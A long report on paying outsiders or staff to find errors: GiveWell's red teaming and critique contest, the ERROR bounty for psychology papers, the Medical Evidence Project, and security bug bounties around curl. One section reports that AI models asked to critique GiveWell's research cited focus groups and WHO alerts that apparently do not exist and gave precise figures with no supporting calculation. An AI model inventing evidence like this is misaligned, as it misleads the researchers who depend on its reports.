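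While reviewing its malaria figures, GiveWell also found a mistake in how it estimated indirect deaths. It had been adding 75% to direct malaria deaths everywhere, to account for children who are weakened by malaria but die of something else. In Lagos, about half of young children's deaths were already counted as malaria deaths, so the adjustment raised the share to nearly 90%. The model would have produced more malaria deaths than total deaths anywhere the direct share was above 57%. GiveWell now adds less where the direct share is high. A contest entrant could have made this criticism using the published spreadsheets, and nobody would have needed to weigh one expert against another to accept it.

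GiveWell seems to have kept the new habit. In May 2026 it approved its largest grant ever, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that staff used three sources for child deaths, questioned local clinicians and hired an independent researcher to repeat their analysis of whether nets work there. The red team probably had little direct effect on the size of the grant, since the extra sources had raised GiveWell's malaria estimate for the country by only about 10% in 2024.

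### A large correction that moved no money

GiveWell had assumed that 5–10% of people would get a net if it didn't fund a campaign, because that was roughly the share in the comparison groups of trials from the 1980s and 1990s. But clinics now hand out many nets at antenatal and vaccination visits. After reviewing surveys and consulting experts, GiveWell estimated that 25–30% of young children would sleep under a net anyway. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the old one measured access to nets and the new one measures use. The correction cut the estimated cost-effectiveness of net campaigns by 20–25%.

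The finding changed no grants, because a campaign that falls from 18x to 14x is still well above a bar of 8x. It therefore adds nothing to the $20 million, although it is much larger than the deworming adjustment that followed the Happier Lives Institute's critique and may be better founded than the new figure for Chad. Counting dollars moved gives more weight to criticisms of programmes near the bar, but a correction to a programme far above it may still matter later if the bar or other costs rise.

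GiveWell raised its estimates for New Incentives by 8–20% after following up the red team's suspicion that they were about 10% too high. Vaccination rates had seemed to be rising quickly in parts of Nigeria before the charity arrived, which would mean that GiveWell was crediting it for babies whose parents would have vaccinated them anyway. A newer survey showed vaccination rising more slowly or even falling. The red team had picked a good question, but GiveWell would have made its estimates worse if it had accepted the criticism without checking it.

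GiveWell scored its own progress on each of the 14 issues between 4 and 8 on a scale of 0 to 10. It postponed most of its planned work on how its grants affect other funders, partly because cuts to US aid were changing what those funders did.

### Comparing the red team with the contest

Both exercises examined GiveWell's models, within about a year of each other, but they differed in nearly every other respect.

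| | Contest, 2022 | Red team, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Critics | Outsiders, who sent 49 eligible entries | About five staff at a time, plus outside experts |
| Scope | Existing cost-effectiveness analyses | Four top charities, including whether to approach them differently |
| Help available | Published spreadsheets and reports | Colleagues who knew the programmes |
| Follow-up | A dashboard of suggestions, and detailed replies to some | Planned next steps for each issue, a forecast and a public count |
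| Money GiveWell says moved | No total | $37 million added, $20 million removed |

Access probably explains part of the difference, because a red teamer who could not find a calculation could ask a colleague. The red team's authority probably explains more. Grant investigators used its report as a to-do list and took up its concerns about malaria data while deciding on the next grant for nets. Contest entrants depended on someone on the staff finding time for their criticism.

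The 40 staff-weeks may have cost GiveWell about as much as the $99,500 in prizes, so the initial search probably doesn't explain the gap by itself. The follow-up was much bigger. GiveWell's staff spent about 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 the year before, and they rebuilt their method for estimating deaths. If GiveWell had put that much work into the 100 suggestions from the contest, some of those might have led it to move money too.

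This is probably not a fair trial of the two designs. The contest came first and may have used up some of the easier criticisms or taught staff where to look. The red team concentrated on four charities that receive large grants, so a correction of the same size could move more dollars. GiveWell also never tried to work out a total for the contest, which may partly explain why there isn't one. Both accounts are GiveWell's own, and no outsider has checked the credit it assigned.

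The red teaming and the contest also overlapped. GiveWell (2024) added the four mistakes to its public list of past errors and credited the red team with raising three of them. The fourth, the failure to check raw data, accounts for most of the money in the count. GiveWell took its examples of that mistake from its paper on uncertainty, which responded to contest entrants. The red team seems to have found the specific problem with deaths in Chad, but the contest may have helped GiveWell notice the general one.

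In June and July 2024 four staff members spent a week red teaming GiveWell's iron grants, with comments from three experts. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Iron Grantmaking* (2025) forecast that over five years the findings would add $1–10 million of grants a year and remove another $1–10 million a year, and promised a follow-up in 2026. The team worried, among other things, that India might have less anaemia than officially reported. An expert pointed out that squeezing a finger hard can dilute the blood sample and make anaemia look more common. GiveWell also mentioned an earlier criticism of the haemoglobin cutoffs, evidently the argument that Kulgod had made in the contest. It still rejected that argument, but saw the difficulty of settling it as a reason to look harder at how anaemia is measured. GiveWell acknowledged that it had picked experts for their knowledge of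 iron programmes and had not sought out sceptics.

### Critiques written by AI

GiveWell does not have enough staff to red team everything it funds. Between May and September 2025 it tried using AI models as critics in six areas: water chlorination, childhood malnutrition, syphilis, malaria vaccines, preventive malaria medicine and bed nets. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the procedure. One model first wrote a 15–20 page summary of the academic literature. Staff gave this summary to a model along with GiveWell's report and some internal documents. They told it to think of 20–30 criticisms, discard any that the report already covered, estimate how much each of the others mattered and return the best 15. Researchers then read the results and picked the criticisms worth pursuing. They tried models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found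 that ChatGPT 5 Pro gave the most consistently useful criticisms.

About 15% of the criticisms seemed useful, and fewer were new to GiveWell. Excluding preventive malaria medicine, for which staff ran three versions of the test, the models produced about 85 criticisms. Staff kept 14, including six (about 7% of the total) that they had not previously considered.

One of the six concerned malnutrition. Charities weigh children when they enter a treatment programme, which is when they are thinnest, and again when they leave. Weight goes up and down naturally, so some of these children would have gained weight without treatment. A simple before-and-after comparison counts that gain as a benefit of the programme. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate and began looking for other ways to model the benefits.

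The other eight of the 14 were problems that staff already knew about but had left out of the material they gave the models. GiveWell took these as a sign that AI can find real faults. A reader objected that a model might have seen GiveWell discuss the same problems elsewhere online and repeated them. GiveWell replied that it had not written about them publicly. For preventive malaria medicine, a human team was red teaming at the same time. The AI models raised some of the same concerns, but nothing new that GiveWell found worth pursuing.

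The supporting evidence was much less reliable than the ideas. One model-generated criticism was that free chlorine dispensers might discourage officials from building piped water systems. GiveWell thought this was plausible but could find no trace of the focus groups in Kenya and Malawi cited as evidence. Another criticism relied on World Health Organization alerts that also appear to be invented. The models' criticisms often included precise figures, such as a 15–25% fall in cost-effectiveness, without any calculation to support them. Some were about data that GiveWell does not use.

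Staff still had to pick out the useful criticisms themselves. They spent about 75 minutes per area, 15 preparing the material and 60 reading the output. In the five areas with countable results, that is about an hour per new idea, not including time to investigate whether it is right. That seems worthwhile for syphilis, where the models also pointed to studies that GiveWell had not read. It is less worthwhile for bed nets, which GiveWell's staff have studied for years. GiveWell did not expect the exercise to change its grants much. By December 2025, its staff had the impression that about 30% of the criticisms from newer models were useful, though they had not repeated the test systematically.

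In *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* (2026), an outsider named Todd argued that GiveWell had blamed AI models for problems caused by its own badly designed process. Todd split the work among several AI agents. Some proposed criticisms of one narrow part of the analysis, another checked every citation, another ran the numbers through GiveWell's spreadsheet, and two debated the remaining criticisms. On water chlorination, 28 of 31 criticisms survived this process, which cost about $30 in computing, and Todd found no invented sources.

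The 90% survival rate is not comparable with GiveWell's 15%, because Todd counted criticisms that passed AI filters, whereas GiveWell counted those that its researchers thought worth their time. Todd acknowledged that the filters might be too lenient. Readers added that Todd had used a different model from GiveWell, and that the agents might have drawn on GiveWell's own published results. Todd answered that any decent model would have done as well, but reported no test of this. It would be fairer to have GiveWell's researchers grade both sets of criticisms without knowing which was which.

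Brendan Phillips, who works on GiveWell's red teaming process, replied to Todd that GiveWell had since built a multi-agent system that performs better than the one it tested in 2025. Most of the agents act as different kinds of critic, and others check the quality of the results. Phillips gave no figures for the improvement. He had earlier predicted that a first pass by AI would be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026. Spreadsheets were still an obstacle when he wrote. GiveWell's most complex spreadsheet models often have more than 1,500 lines across ten or more tabs, and when Phillips asked an AI coding tool to convert them into a form that AI models can read more easily, it tended to take shortcuts or run out of memory.

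## Paying researchers to find errors in published papers

GiveWell pays for criticism of its own research and can act on any criticism it accepts. Scientists who pay people to find errors are mostly checking other people's papers, and journals control the published versions. ERROR, a scheme of this kind at the University of Bern, has produced careful reviews, but it had published only four by July 2025, and there is no public sign that any journal has corrected a paper because of one.

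Malte Elson, the psychologist who leads ERROR, illustrates the need for it with a 2010 paper on government debt by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which influenced austerity policies in Europe. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) reports that Thomas Herndon, a PhD student, tried to reproduce the results for a class assignment in 2013. He found that a key calculation covered only 15 of the 20 countries Reinhart and Rogoff had meant to include, a mistake that might never have come to light without the assignment. Reinhart and Rogoff supplied their data and admitted the mistake, but they still think their overall conclusion is sound.

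### How a review works

Elson started ERROR in February 2024 with Ian Hussey, who studies research methods at Bern, and the psychologist Ruben Arslan. They choose papers published in respected psychology journals since 2015 that other researchers keep citing. They write to the authors for permission, partly because only the authors can supply the underlying data and code.

If the authors agree, the organisers look for a reviewer with the right technical skills and no conflict of interest. The reviewer checks for mistakes in the code, mismatches between the code and the text, statistics that do not support the conclusions, and inaccurate citations. The authors answer questions during the review and can write a formal reply. A third person, the recommender, decides how serious the errors are and what the authors should do about them. The organisers then post the review, the reply and the recommendation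 online.

| Who gets paid | For what | Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Checking the paper | Up to 1,000 |
| Reviewer | Finding errors, with more for serious ones | A bonus, up to a maximum of 2,500 |
| Authors | Supplying data and answering questions | 250 |
| Authors | Having no errors, or only minor ones | 250 more |

ERROR copied its sliding scale of bonuses from the bounties that software companies pay for security flaws. The largest bonuses go to reviewers whose findings lead to a major correction notice or a retraction. This gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate, so it matters that someone else rates the errors.

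Elson described the project in *The ERROR project*, a July 2025 post on a statistics blog. A commenter suggested that authors might plant mistakes and split the bounty with a friend. An organiser replied that authors cannot nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. Elson added that planting an error and waiting years for the paper to become influential would be a poor way to earn a few thousand francs.

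The organisers planned to publish 100 reviews in four years with 250,000 francs from the university, or 2,500 francs per review. Reviewing a paper with no errors costs up to 1,500 francs in fees, so the budget can cover a fair number of bonuses if it doesn't also have to pay for the organisers' time.

### The Wessel review: small errors and no correction

The first researcher whose work ERROR reviewed was Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa who had been at college with Elson. The two discussed which paper to use. Wessel told The Transmitter (*Bounty hunting for blunders*, 2024) that the only requirement was a paper with no co-authors. That way, nobody would have to ask a former student without a permanent job to submit to a public search for mistakes.

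The paper they chose, Wessel's *Prepotent motor activity and inhibitory control demands* (2018), is about a standard test of self-control. Participants respond to one signal and hold back when they see another. Holding back takes effort only if people have got used to responding, so the second signal has to be rarer and the trials have to follow each other quickly. Wessel compared electrical activity in the brain's motor cortex under different versions of the task. Wessel also reviewed the literature and found that about 40% of studies had used unsuitable settings.

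Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford University, concentrated on the literature review and checked a tenth of the papers it covered. He found a coding mistake in one figure, papers the search had missed and numbers Wessel had copied wrongly. None of these errors affected the results.

Wessel then asked trainees to recheck every paper in the literature review. They found more mistakes and made some new ones, so Wessel calculated how likely it was that errors remained. Nature reports a 96% chance that the dataset still contained at least one error that the review had not caught. The Transmitter reports a 52% chance of a narrower event, that Wessel and a trainee had both made the same error and never noticed.

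High figures like these are less alarming than they sound. Suppose that a dataset contains 1,000 numbers copied by hand, and that each has a 0.3% chance of being wrong after checking. The chance that all 1,000 are right is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. The dataset therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error, although on average only three numbers are wrong. Three errors would barely change a finding that 40% of studies used unsuitable settings.

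Wessel reported the errors to the journal's editor, who decided they did not warrant a correction. That seems reasonable for mistakes this small, but it means the journal's readers have no list of errors that the author has openly acknowledged. The review may have had more effect in Wessel's laboratory, where two people now check every number copied by hand from a paper. Wessel also discussed ERROR at length in a lab meeting and thought it had shown many people the value of checking code.

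### Hehman and colleagues: an error in a core conclusion

In January 2025 ERROR published a much more serious verdict, on a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues. They had reported that US police kill a disproportionate number of Black people in regions where white residents show more implicit racial bias. They measured bias with implicit association tests, which infer attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories. One test measured general prejudice, and another measured how strongly people associate Black people with weapons. They concluded that both kinds of bias were associated with the killings after accounting for major demographic differences.

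*Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)* explains an error in the paper's statistical model. The model's outcome was roughly the Black share of people killed by police minus the Black share of the population. Subtracting the population share does not adjust for it, although it appears to.

Police in two hypothetical regions kill Black residents at exactly twice the rate of everyone else. In the first, 5% of residents are Black, and they make up 9.5% of those killed, a difference of 4.5 percentage points. In the second, 30% of residents are Black, and they make up 46% of those killed, a difference of 16 points. The second region looks more than three times as bad, although the relative danger is the same. If white residents of regions like the second also score higher on the prejudice test, the model will show a link between prejudice and killings even if none exists.

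The reviewer, Will Lowe, reproduced the original analysis. When he used a model that adjusted better for population share, the general prejudice test no longer had a statistically significant relationship with police killings. That removes the evidence for a relationship but doesn't show that there isn't one. The weapons test still predicted killings, so part of the original conclusion held.

The recommender classed this as a major error affecting a core conclusion. The authors were to acknowledge it in future discussions of the paper and ask the journal for a correction. Hehman publicised the verdict, and other researchers praised the response as a model of how to take criticism. There is no obvious sign that the journal has published a correction.

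A bounty should be good at buying this sort of criticism. Anyone with the data can check Lowe's argument by running both models and seeing the result change. The argument also concerned a politically important finding that had been in print for more than six years. But unless the journal has revised the paper, the public record shows that the criticism reached only the second of the five steps, investigation.

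### Plenty of money, too few reviewers

ERROR needed to finish a review about every two weeks to publish 100 in four years. By June 2024 it had finished one and had 12 more under way, and that August Hussey expected to post three in September. In a July 2025 letter, Elson put the total at four, including the reviews of Wessel and of Hehman and colleagues. At that pace, ERROR would publish about 11 by the time its funding ends in January 2028.

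The project seems to have announced no further reports that year. Most later social media posts by ERROR (2025) shared other people's work on scientific errors. In April 2026 the organisers still had too few willing reviewers and added a journal so that reviews would count as publications.

The organisers struggled from the start to find willing authors. By August 2024 they had selected 134 papers and obtained permission for 17. Most of the other authors did not reply. Some said that the data no longer existed, or that they could not legally share it. At that rate the organisers would have to approach nearly 800 sets of authors to get permission for 100 papers.

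Yet permission cannot have been the only obstacle, or even the main one. In August 2024, ERROR had permission from 17 sets of authors, but 11 months later it had published only four reviews, leaving at least 13 papers with permission but no published review. Some of those reviews may have been nearly finished or waiting for an author's reply, but the lack of reviewers seems the most likely reason for most of the delay.

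Low pay is the simplest explanation. Wessel gave the example of a postdoctoral researcher earning $58,000 a year who might look for errors for $1,000, a little less than a week's salary. A thorough check of unfamiliar data and code can easily take longer than a week, and only a reviewer who finds something serious can count on a much larger payment. Poldrack agreed that strong enough financial incentives could work, but took part because it sounded fun.

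ERROR probably had the money to test whether higher fees would reduce the shortage. Even if each of the four reviews had earned the full base fee plus a bonus of 2,500 francs, the total, including the authors' payments, would have been only about 15,000 francs, or 6% of the grant. The organisers could have doubled the fees for some papers and seen whether more people accepted. There is no sign that they did, so nobody knows how much higher fees would help.

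Damage to relationships is harder to fix with money. Someone who understands a paper well enough to check it often works in the same small field as its authors, and may later need a reference or a job from them. Hussey told Nature that suitable reviewers are often PhD students or postdoctoral researchers, and that the authors whose work they would question are more established. A thousand francs is poor compensation for antagonizing someone who may later sit on a hiring committee. Poldrack, a full professor at Stanford, had much less to fear. The people with the most time and the most up-to-date technical skills may therefore be the least likely to review.

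Lack of career credit adds to the problem. A review can take as much skill as a paper, but hiring and promotion committees tend to count papers. Judging by the new journal, the organisers think this matters a lot. The journal is worth trying, and its cost is small for a project that is short of reviewers rather than money. But it doesn't help anyone worried about offending a senior colleague, and formal publication may make the offence more conspicuous.

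There may also be too few people who can do the work. Hussey thinks a reviewer may need more technical knowledge than the authors, because a reviewer has to know which kinds of error are likely. Hussey began teaching a master's course on error detection at Bern in 2023, and King's College London ran a similar course at a summer school in 2024. Training takes time, but it would add candidates without requiring anyone to accept more risk.

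The evidence does not distinguish between these explanations, and they probably interact. The fee has to be higher when a review does less for the reviewer's career and puts it at more risk.

### What the authors' consent leaves out

ERROR is meant to estimate how common errors are in the scientific literature. One of the four papers in its sample had a major error, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 80%. A larger sample would narrow that range but would not remove the bias from asking permission.

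Suppose 300 of 1,000 papers have major errors, and authors agree to a review for 15% of the sound papers but only 5% of the flawed ones, perhaps because the flawed papers' authors kept worse records or already have doubts. The organisers then get permission to review 105 sound papers and 15 flawed ones, an overall acceptance rate of 12%, which is close to what ERROR has seen. Reviewers who caught every error would report a rate of 12.5%, when the true rate is 30%. Reviewing all 120 papers would not reveal the problem, because the missing information is about papers they were not allowed to check.

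The bias probably runs in this direction, but its size is unknown. Authors who have lost their data cannot take part, and people who keep careless records plausibly analyse data carelessly too. Authors who have committed fraud have a strong reason not to answer. In Wessel's case, the author also helped to choose the paper, which is another form of selection.

In the letter published in *The ERROR project*, Elson acknowledged that requiring consent means ERROR will never look at many highly cited papers. The organisers accept this because they need the data and want researchers to tolerate the project. Authors who consent also promise to act on the verdict.

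The bias matters a great deal for ERROR's other aim, which is to work out whether funders should routinely pay for error detection, but less for a reader who only wants to know whether a particular paper is right. Elson argues that funders lose twice when research is wrong, first on the faulty study and again on the better project they could have supported. *ERROR* lists the costs to compare, including further grants that build on flawed work. Estimating how much error detection would save requires knowing how many errors typical papers contain, including papers whose authors never reply.

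### Journals can decline to act

The authors' promise to ERROR does not bind the journal. They can request a correction, but the editor decides whether to publish it. The editor did not ask for the review, has to spend time assessing it, and gets little credit for publicizing a mistake in the journal.

A journal may refuse to retract a paper even after an institution finds misconduct. Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts a paper it published with a missing table*, a page that covers several disputes, describes one over a 2015 paper co-authored by the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini. The president of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden told the journal Respiration that the institute had investigated and found misconduct, and asked it to retract the paper. The journal refused and chose to publish the institute's letter alongside the authors' response. It did not change its decision when the president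 put some of the correspondence online.

In other cases the journal acts, but slowly. Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts GLP-1 study after researcher questions central finding* notes that a Lancet journal retracted a paper on treating COVID-19 with the diabetes drug metformin nearly two years after the paper's authors had requested a correction. This delay occurred even though the authors were on the critics' side, which is the situation ERROR tries to create.

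Judging by figures for larger groups of papers, these cases do not seem unusual. In 2019 researchers notified journals of serious concerns about 172 clinical trials. More than five years later the journals had retracted only 22 of them, according to a summary of the team's BMJ article that ERROR shared. Systematic reviews, clinical guidelines and consensus statements had cited the unretracted trials 1,989 times. The concerns were about the trials' integrity, a more serious matter than most of what ERROR's reviewers look for. Some of the concerns may have been mistaken, so the low retraction rate does not by itself prove that the editors were wrong.

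A retraction may not change much either, unless the people who relied on the paper go back and check. *Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?* quotes a study by Avenell and colleagues, who examined 68 reviews, guidelines and later trials that cited one group of discredited trial reports. They judged that 13 of the guidelines and reviews would probably reach different findings without the discredited trials. By 2018 only one of the 68 seemed to have been reassessed, and its authors published a correction.

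Psychological Science has introduced detailed checks for errors, including whether someone else can reproduce an article's calculations. The journal has already agreed to these checks and can delay publication until the authors fix any problems. Wessel and Poldrack doubted that many journals would do the same. Wessel thought publishers could easily afford to pay for error checks but would not want to lose the profit, and Poldrack said journals already struggle to find ordinary peer reviewers.

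Arslan, one of ERROR's founders, offers a bounty on errors in his own papers. The rewards in *Bug Bounty Program* start with a beer for a typo and €10 for a coding error that changes a number in a supplement. He promises to pay within about two months or explain publicly why the report was wrong. For serious errors, he also promises to start the correction or retraction process, but he gives no date for the correction because co-authors have a say.

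### Choosing papers by the harm they could do

The Medical Evidence Project tries to work without needing authors' permission or waiting for journals to act. It began in June 2025 with $900,000 over two years from Open Philanthropy, which also ran the AI Worldviews Contest. Its yearly budget is about six times ERROR's. It pays a small staff, instead of offering bounties, to look for unreliable papers that affect how doctors treat patients.

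Past cases support this choice. The Center for Scientific Integrity (2025), which runs the project, explained at the launch that European guidelines once recommended drugs called beta blockers before major surgery on the basis of the DECREASE trials, which investigators later discredited for misconduct. Dozens of reviews and guidelines on osteoporosis had included trials by Yoshihiro Sato, who fabricated results. A bad trial used in a treatment guideline can harm patients, whereas a highly cited psychology paper may influence only other psychologists.

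The project's analysts mostly look for numbers in a published paper that cannot all be true, so they can start without the authors' data. One of their tools, GRIM-U, checks results from the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two groups by ranking everyone's scores together. With three animals in each group and no tied scores, there are only 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the groups. In the most extreme result, all three animals in one group outrank all three in the other. This happens in 2 of the 20 arrangements, so an exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 0.1. If a paper reports 0.02 from such a test, something is wrong with the test, the group sizes or the data. A check like this cannot show which, and it will miss invented data that happen to be consistent.

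James Heathers, the project's director, complained on the blog jamesclaims that investigators are slow and unaccountable, and that nobody enforces the profession's own guidelines. If analysts find a serious danger to patients, the project plans to write a report, pay for an internal peer review if the problem is serious enough, and go straight to the press instead of waiting for journals. It can use Retraction Watch, a news site with the same parent organisation. Heathers also invites tips and lets informants stay anonymous, which should help people who would be afraid to sign a review.

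Publishing criticism quickly may make authors who have not consented feel ambushed, and a mistaken accusation could frighten patients away from a treatment that works. Even after the criticism is public, the committee that wrote a guideline using the paper still has to decide that the criticism is right and revise its advice.

The project has produced few results so far. About a year after the launch, Polytechnique Insights' *How to spot errors in medical research publications* found its visible output limited. Alice Dreger, the project's editor, replied that the first year was always meant for building a system to decide which papers deserve close analysis. The team has had to work around legal limits on collecting articles automatically and tune its software to avoid flagging sound papers.

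In the one case that has become public, the team found that the data in a study of a surgical device were internally inconsistent. According to Retraction Watch, the device's makers marketed it for use in people, although they had apparently tested it on only six rats. The finding could protect patients, but the study was not the kind of paper that treatment guidelines are based on. Heathers had predicted that cases outside the main mission would take some of the team's time early on.

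The project has no retraction or guideline change on record yet. Heathers eventually wants to estimate how many patients benefit when someone re-examines the evidence for a treatment. To do that, the team would have to find a guideline that relied on a faulty paper, record what it recommended before the criticism, and show that the criticism led doctors to change their practice.

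## Security bug bounties

A software company that pays for reports of security flaws can repair its own product, whereas only the journal can correct a published paper that ERROR's reviewers show to be wrong. Largely for that reason, it is easier to trace how criticism led to a decision in bug bounties than in contests or error bounties. It is much harder to tell how much safer the repairs make anyone. Since 2025, AI has also made flaws so easy to report that some sponsors now have more trouble sorting the reports than finding the flaws.

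### From scope to advisory

A sponsor first publishes a scope, which lists the products outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw that qualify. Google's rules sort products into tiers by how widely a flaw in them could do harm, and set a maximum reward for each tier and type of flaw (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, 2025).

Security researchers (people who look for flaws) also need a promise that the sponsor will not sue them, because anti-hacking laws are broad and often unclear about people who are trying to help. *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* describes bounty terms as an alternative legal regime that companies have built from standard contracts. In *Hacking for good*, Sridhar and Ng (2021) cite a survey of 1,698 leading researchers on HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations. Nearly a quarter had kept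 a flaw to themselves because the company concerned had no policy to protect them.

The sponsor's staff triage each report by deciding whether it is valid, invalid or a duplicate, and how urgent it is. Most reports to Google do not identify a bug that its engineers need to fix.

The most useful thing a report can contain is a reproducer, a script or small program that triggers the flaw. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs on perhaps 30 billion phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) and other posts on his blog, he explains how the project handles reports. He asks researchers to include a reproducer because the maintainers will otherwise have to write one. If it works on their machine, they know the behaviour is real and can turn the reproducer into an automatic test that will fail if the flaw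 returns.

The staff next rate the flaw's severity, which usually determines the payment. Developers then release a patch and publish an advisory that describes the flaw and lists the affected versions. The flaw also gets a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of security flaws. Sponsors normally keep the details of serious flaws private until the patch is out, because attackers could use them.

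### One report and an early release

On September 15, 2026, Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported that curl sometimes kept using memory after releasing it. In rare circumstances, a malicious server could have used the flaw to run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Tong supplied a complete reproducer, and curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it high, the second-highest of its four severity levels. The last curl flaw that serious dated from October 2023.

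The team had planned to release the next version of curl eight weeks after the previous one, on about October 28, but released it on October 14 instead. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced the new date in advance and gave this one report as the reason. This is a documented decision change because the public record contains the original plan, the criticism, the changed plan and the link between them.

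Part of the fifth step, checking that the change was right, is also unusually easy here, because anyone can run the reproducer on the new version and see whether the flaw has gone. This test can't show whether the early release protected anybody. Stenberg thought that a successful attack was unlikely and that an attempt would probably just have crashed the program.

Tong received no bounty from curl, which had stopped paying for reports more than seven months earlier. The case is good evidence that claims both sides can check are valuable, but it doesn't show whether money brings in more such claims.

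### Paying on proof

A sponsor can safely promise money to strangers when both sides can run the same test and the sponsor gains from the fix. The test protects both sides, because a researcher whose code doesn't reproduce the flaw has no claim, and a sponsor who denies a flaw knows that the researcher can show it to someone else. The sponsor also has a reason to act, since it would much rather hear about a flaw from a researcher than from an attacker.

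ERROR can test criticisms, but journals usually gain little from corrections. GiveWell has no test to find the correct number of malaria deaths in Chad, though it would benefit from knowing it.

Even in security, demonstrating a bug doesn't always settle whether it counts as a vulnerability. In December 2025 a researcher showed that curl could accept a website's security certificate when it should have rejected it, if the site's name began with a dot. The maintainers agreed, fixed the mistake and added tests. But they refused to list it as a vulnerability, because such names don't work on the public internet and an attacker would generally need access to the victim's machine already. The researcher appealed to MITRE, which settles disputes over the CVE list. MITRE took more than four months to rule in curl's favour, after asking for its reasons three times between February and June 2026.

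Bounties intensify disputes over how serious a flaw is, because the sponsor saves money by rating it minor and the researcher earns more if it is rated serious. LWN, a news site about free software, reported Stenberg's explanation that people label every report critical because they hope for a large payment.

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. The worst problems were unresponsive sponsors and disputes over how sponsors graded reports. Some bug hunters were also unhappy with the platforms that were supposed to mediate.

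Since October 26, 2026, the curl project has handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public. The maintainers still decide, but anyone can now see how they reached a decision and dispute it, including the severity rating.

### What larger rewards buy

Most research on bounties describes a period when people wrote nearly all the reports. It is still useful for understanding how people respond to rewards, but its figures for the volume and validity of reports are out of date.

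*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox. These reports accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Each programme cost about $190,000 a year, which the researchers thought compared well with hiring full-time staff. Most recipients received only one reward. The figures don't show how many of these flaws people would have reported without payment, or how many the companies would soon have found on their own.

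A new programme attracts a burst of attention that soon fades. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries fell roughly in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme with 20 discoveries in its first week would have about eight in its tenth and three in its hundredth. Later discoveries earned more on average, but not enough to offset the falling chance of making one, so a researcher would do better to move to a new programme. In the simplest version of the paper's model, each additional programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one.

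Sridhar and Ng doubted this last result, suggesting that companies might start programmes because existing ones were receiving many reports. But that would make launches and reports rise together, which would seem to hide a negative effect rather than create one. Their own data were better, with about 3,800 monthly observations from August 2014 to January 2020, and covered private programmes that researchers can join only by invitation. To isolate the effect of new programmes, they used the number of recent data breaches in the United States, assuming that breaches push companies to start programmes but do not otherwise affect reports to existing ones. The estimated effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

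They did find that older programmes received fewer reports. Programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, a large difference when the median programme received four. But an earlier Stanford thesis with the same title, using a similar method, found that new programmes did take reports from existing ones, and did not confirm that reports decline with age. The results evidently depend a good deal on the data and the model.

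Sridhar and Ng's best-known finding is that higher pay brings in few additional reports. In their main models, a 1% increase in the average bounty was associated with about 0.007 to 0.008 more valid reports a month. For a programme that receives four a month, that is an increase of less than 0.2%, so raising bounties by 10% would bring in only 1–2% more reports. Sridhar and Ng concluded that researchers care mostly about things other than money. But they had no measure of severity, so their model counted a trivial flaw and a disastrous one as one report each. They acknowledged that this probably made researchers look less responsive to pay than they are.

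In July 2024, Google raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 confirmed flaws from 487 researchers. The total rose by about 37%, although they could not show that the higher rewards caused this. The response varied greatly between the kinds of flaw Google most wanted. These categories overlap in the table.

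| Kind of flaw | Additional flaws per month | Increase in flaws for each 1% increase in average payment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the most sensitive products | 3.0 | 7.2% | 2.2–32.4% |
| In a report that staff marked as exceptional | 3.2 | 1.3% | 0.4–5.4% |
| Of high or critical severity | 5.5 | 0.24% | 0.08–0.58% |

The last figure is close to Sridhar and Ng's. The first is far larger but is based on few flaws, so its range is wide. Two other Google programmes that left their rewards unchanged saw no significant increase, so the reward change is a plausible cause. However, all the study's authors were affiliated with Google, and its staff decided which reports were exceptional.

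The higher rewards attracted a small group of unusually productive newcomers and drew existing researchers towards more valuable targets, but they did not increase the number of newcomers each month. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants report flaws they come across by chance, while a few professionals go where the pay is best. That would explain why higher rewards barely affect the total number of reports but do increase the number of difficult ones. It also fits the survey by Akgul and colleagues, in which researchers ranked money and learning as the main benefits and reputation among the least important.

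Higher rewards probably won't bring in many more reports, but a sponsor that needs a few highly skilled people, as ERROR does, has more reason to try them.

### The cost of handling reports

Opening a programme to everyone brings in many more bad reports. According to Sridhar and Ng, public programmes on HackerOne involved 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones but received about ten times as many invalid reports. They also cite an estimate that an average public programme cost $85,000 a year and found 156 flaws, or about $545 each. That estimate excludes platform fees, programme management and the staff time spent sorting reports.

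For small projects, the main burden can be staff time. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that he was spending almost all his working days on security reports. He had to check each claim, work out when the mistake entered the code, write a patch and draft an advisory.

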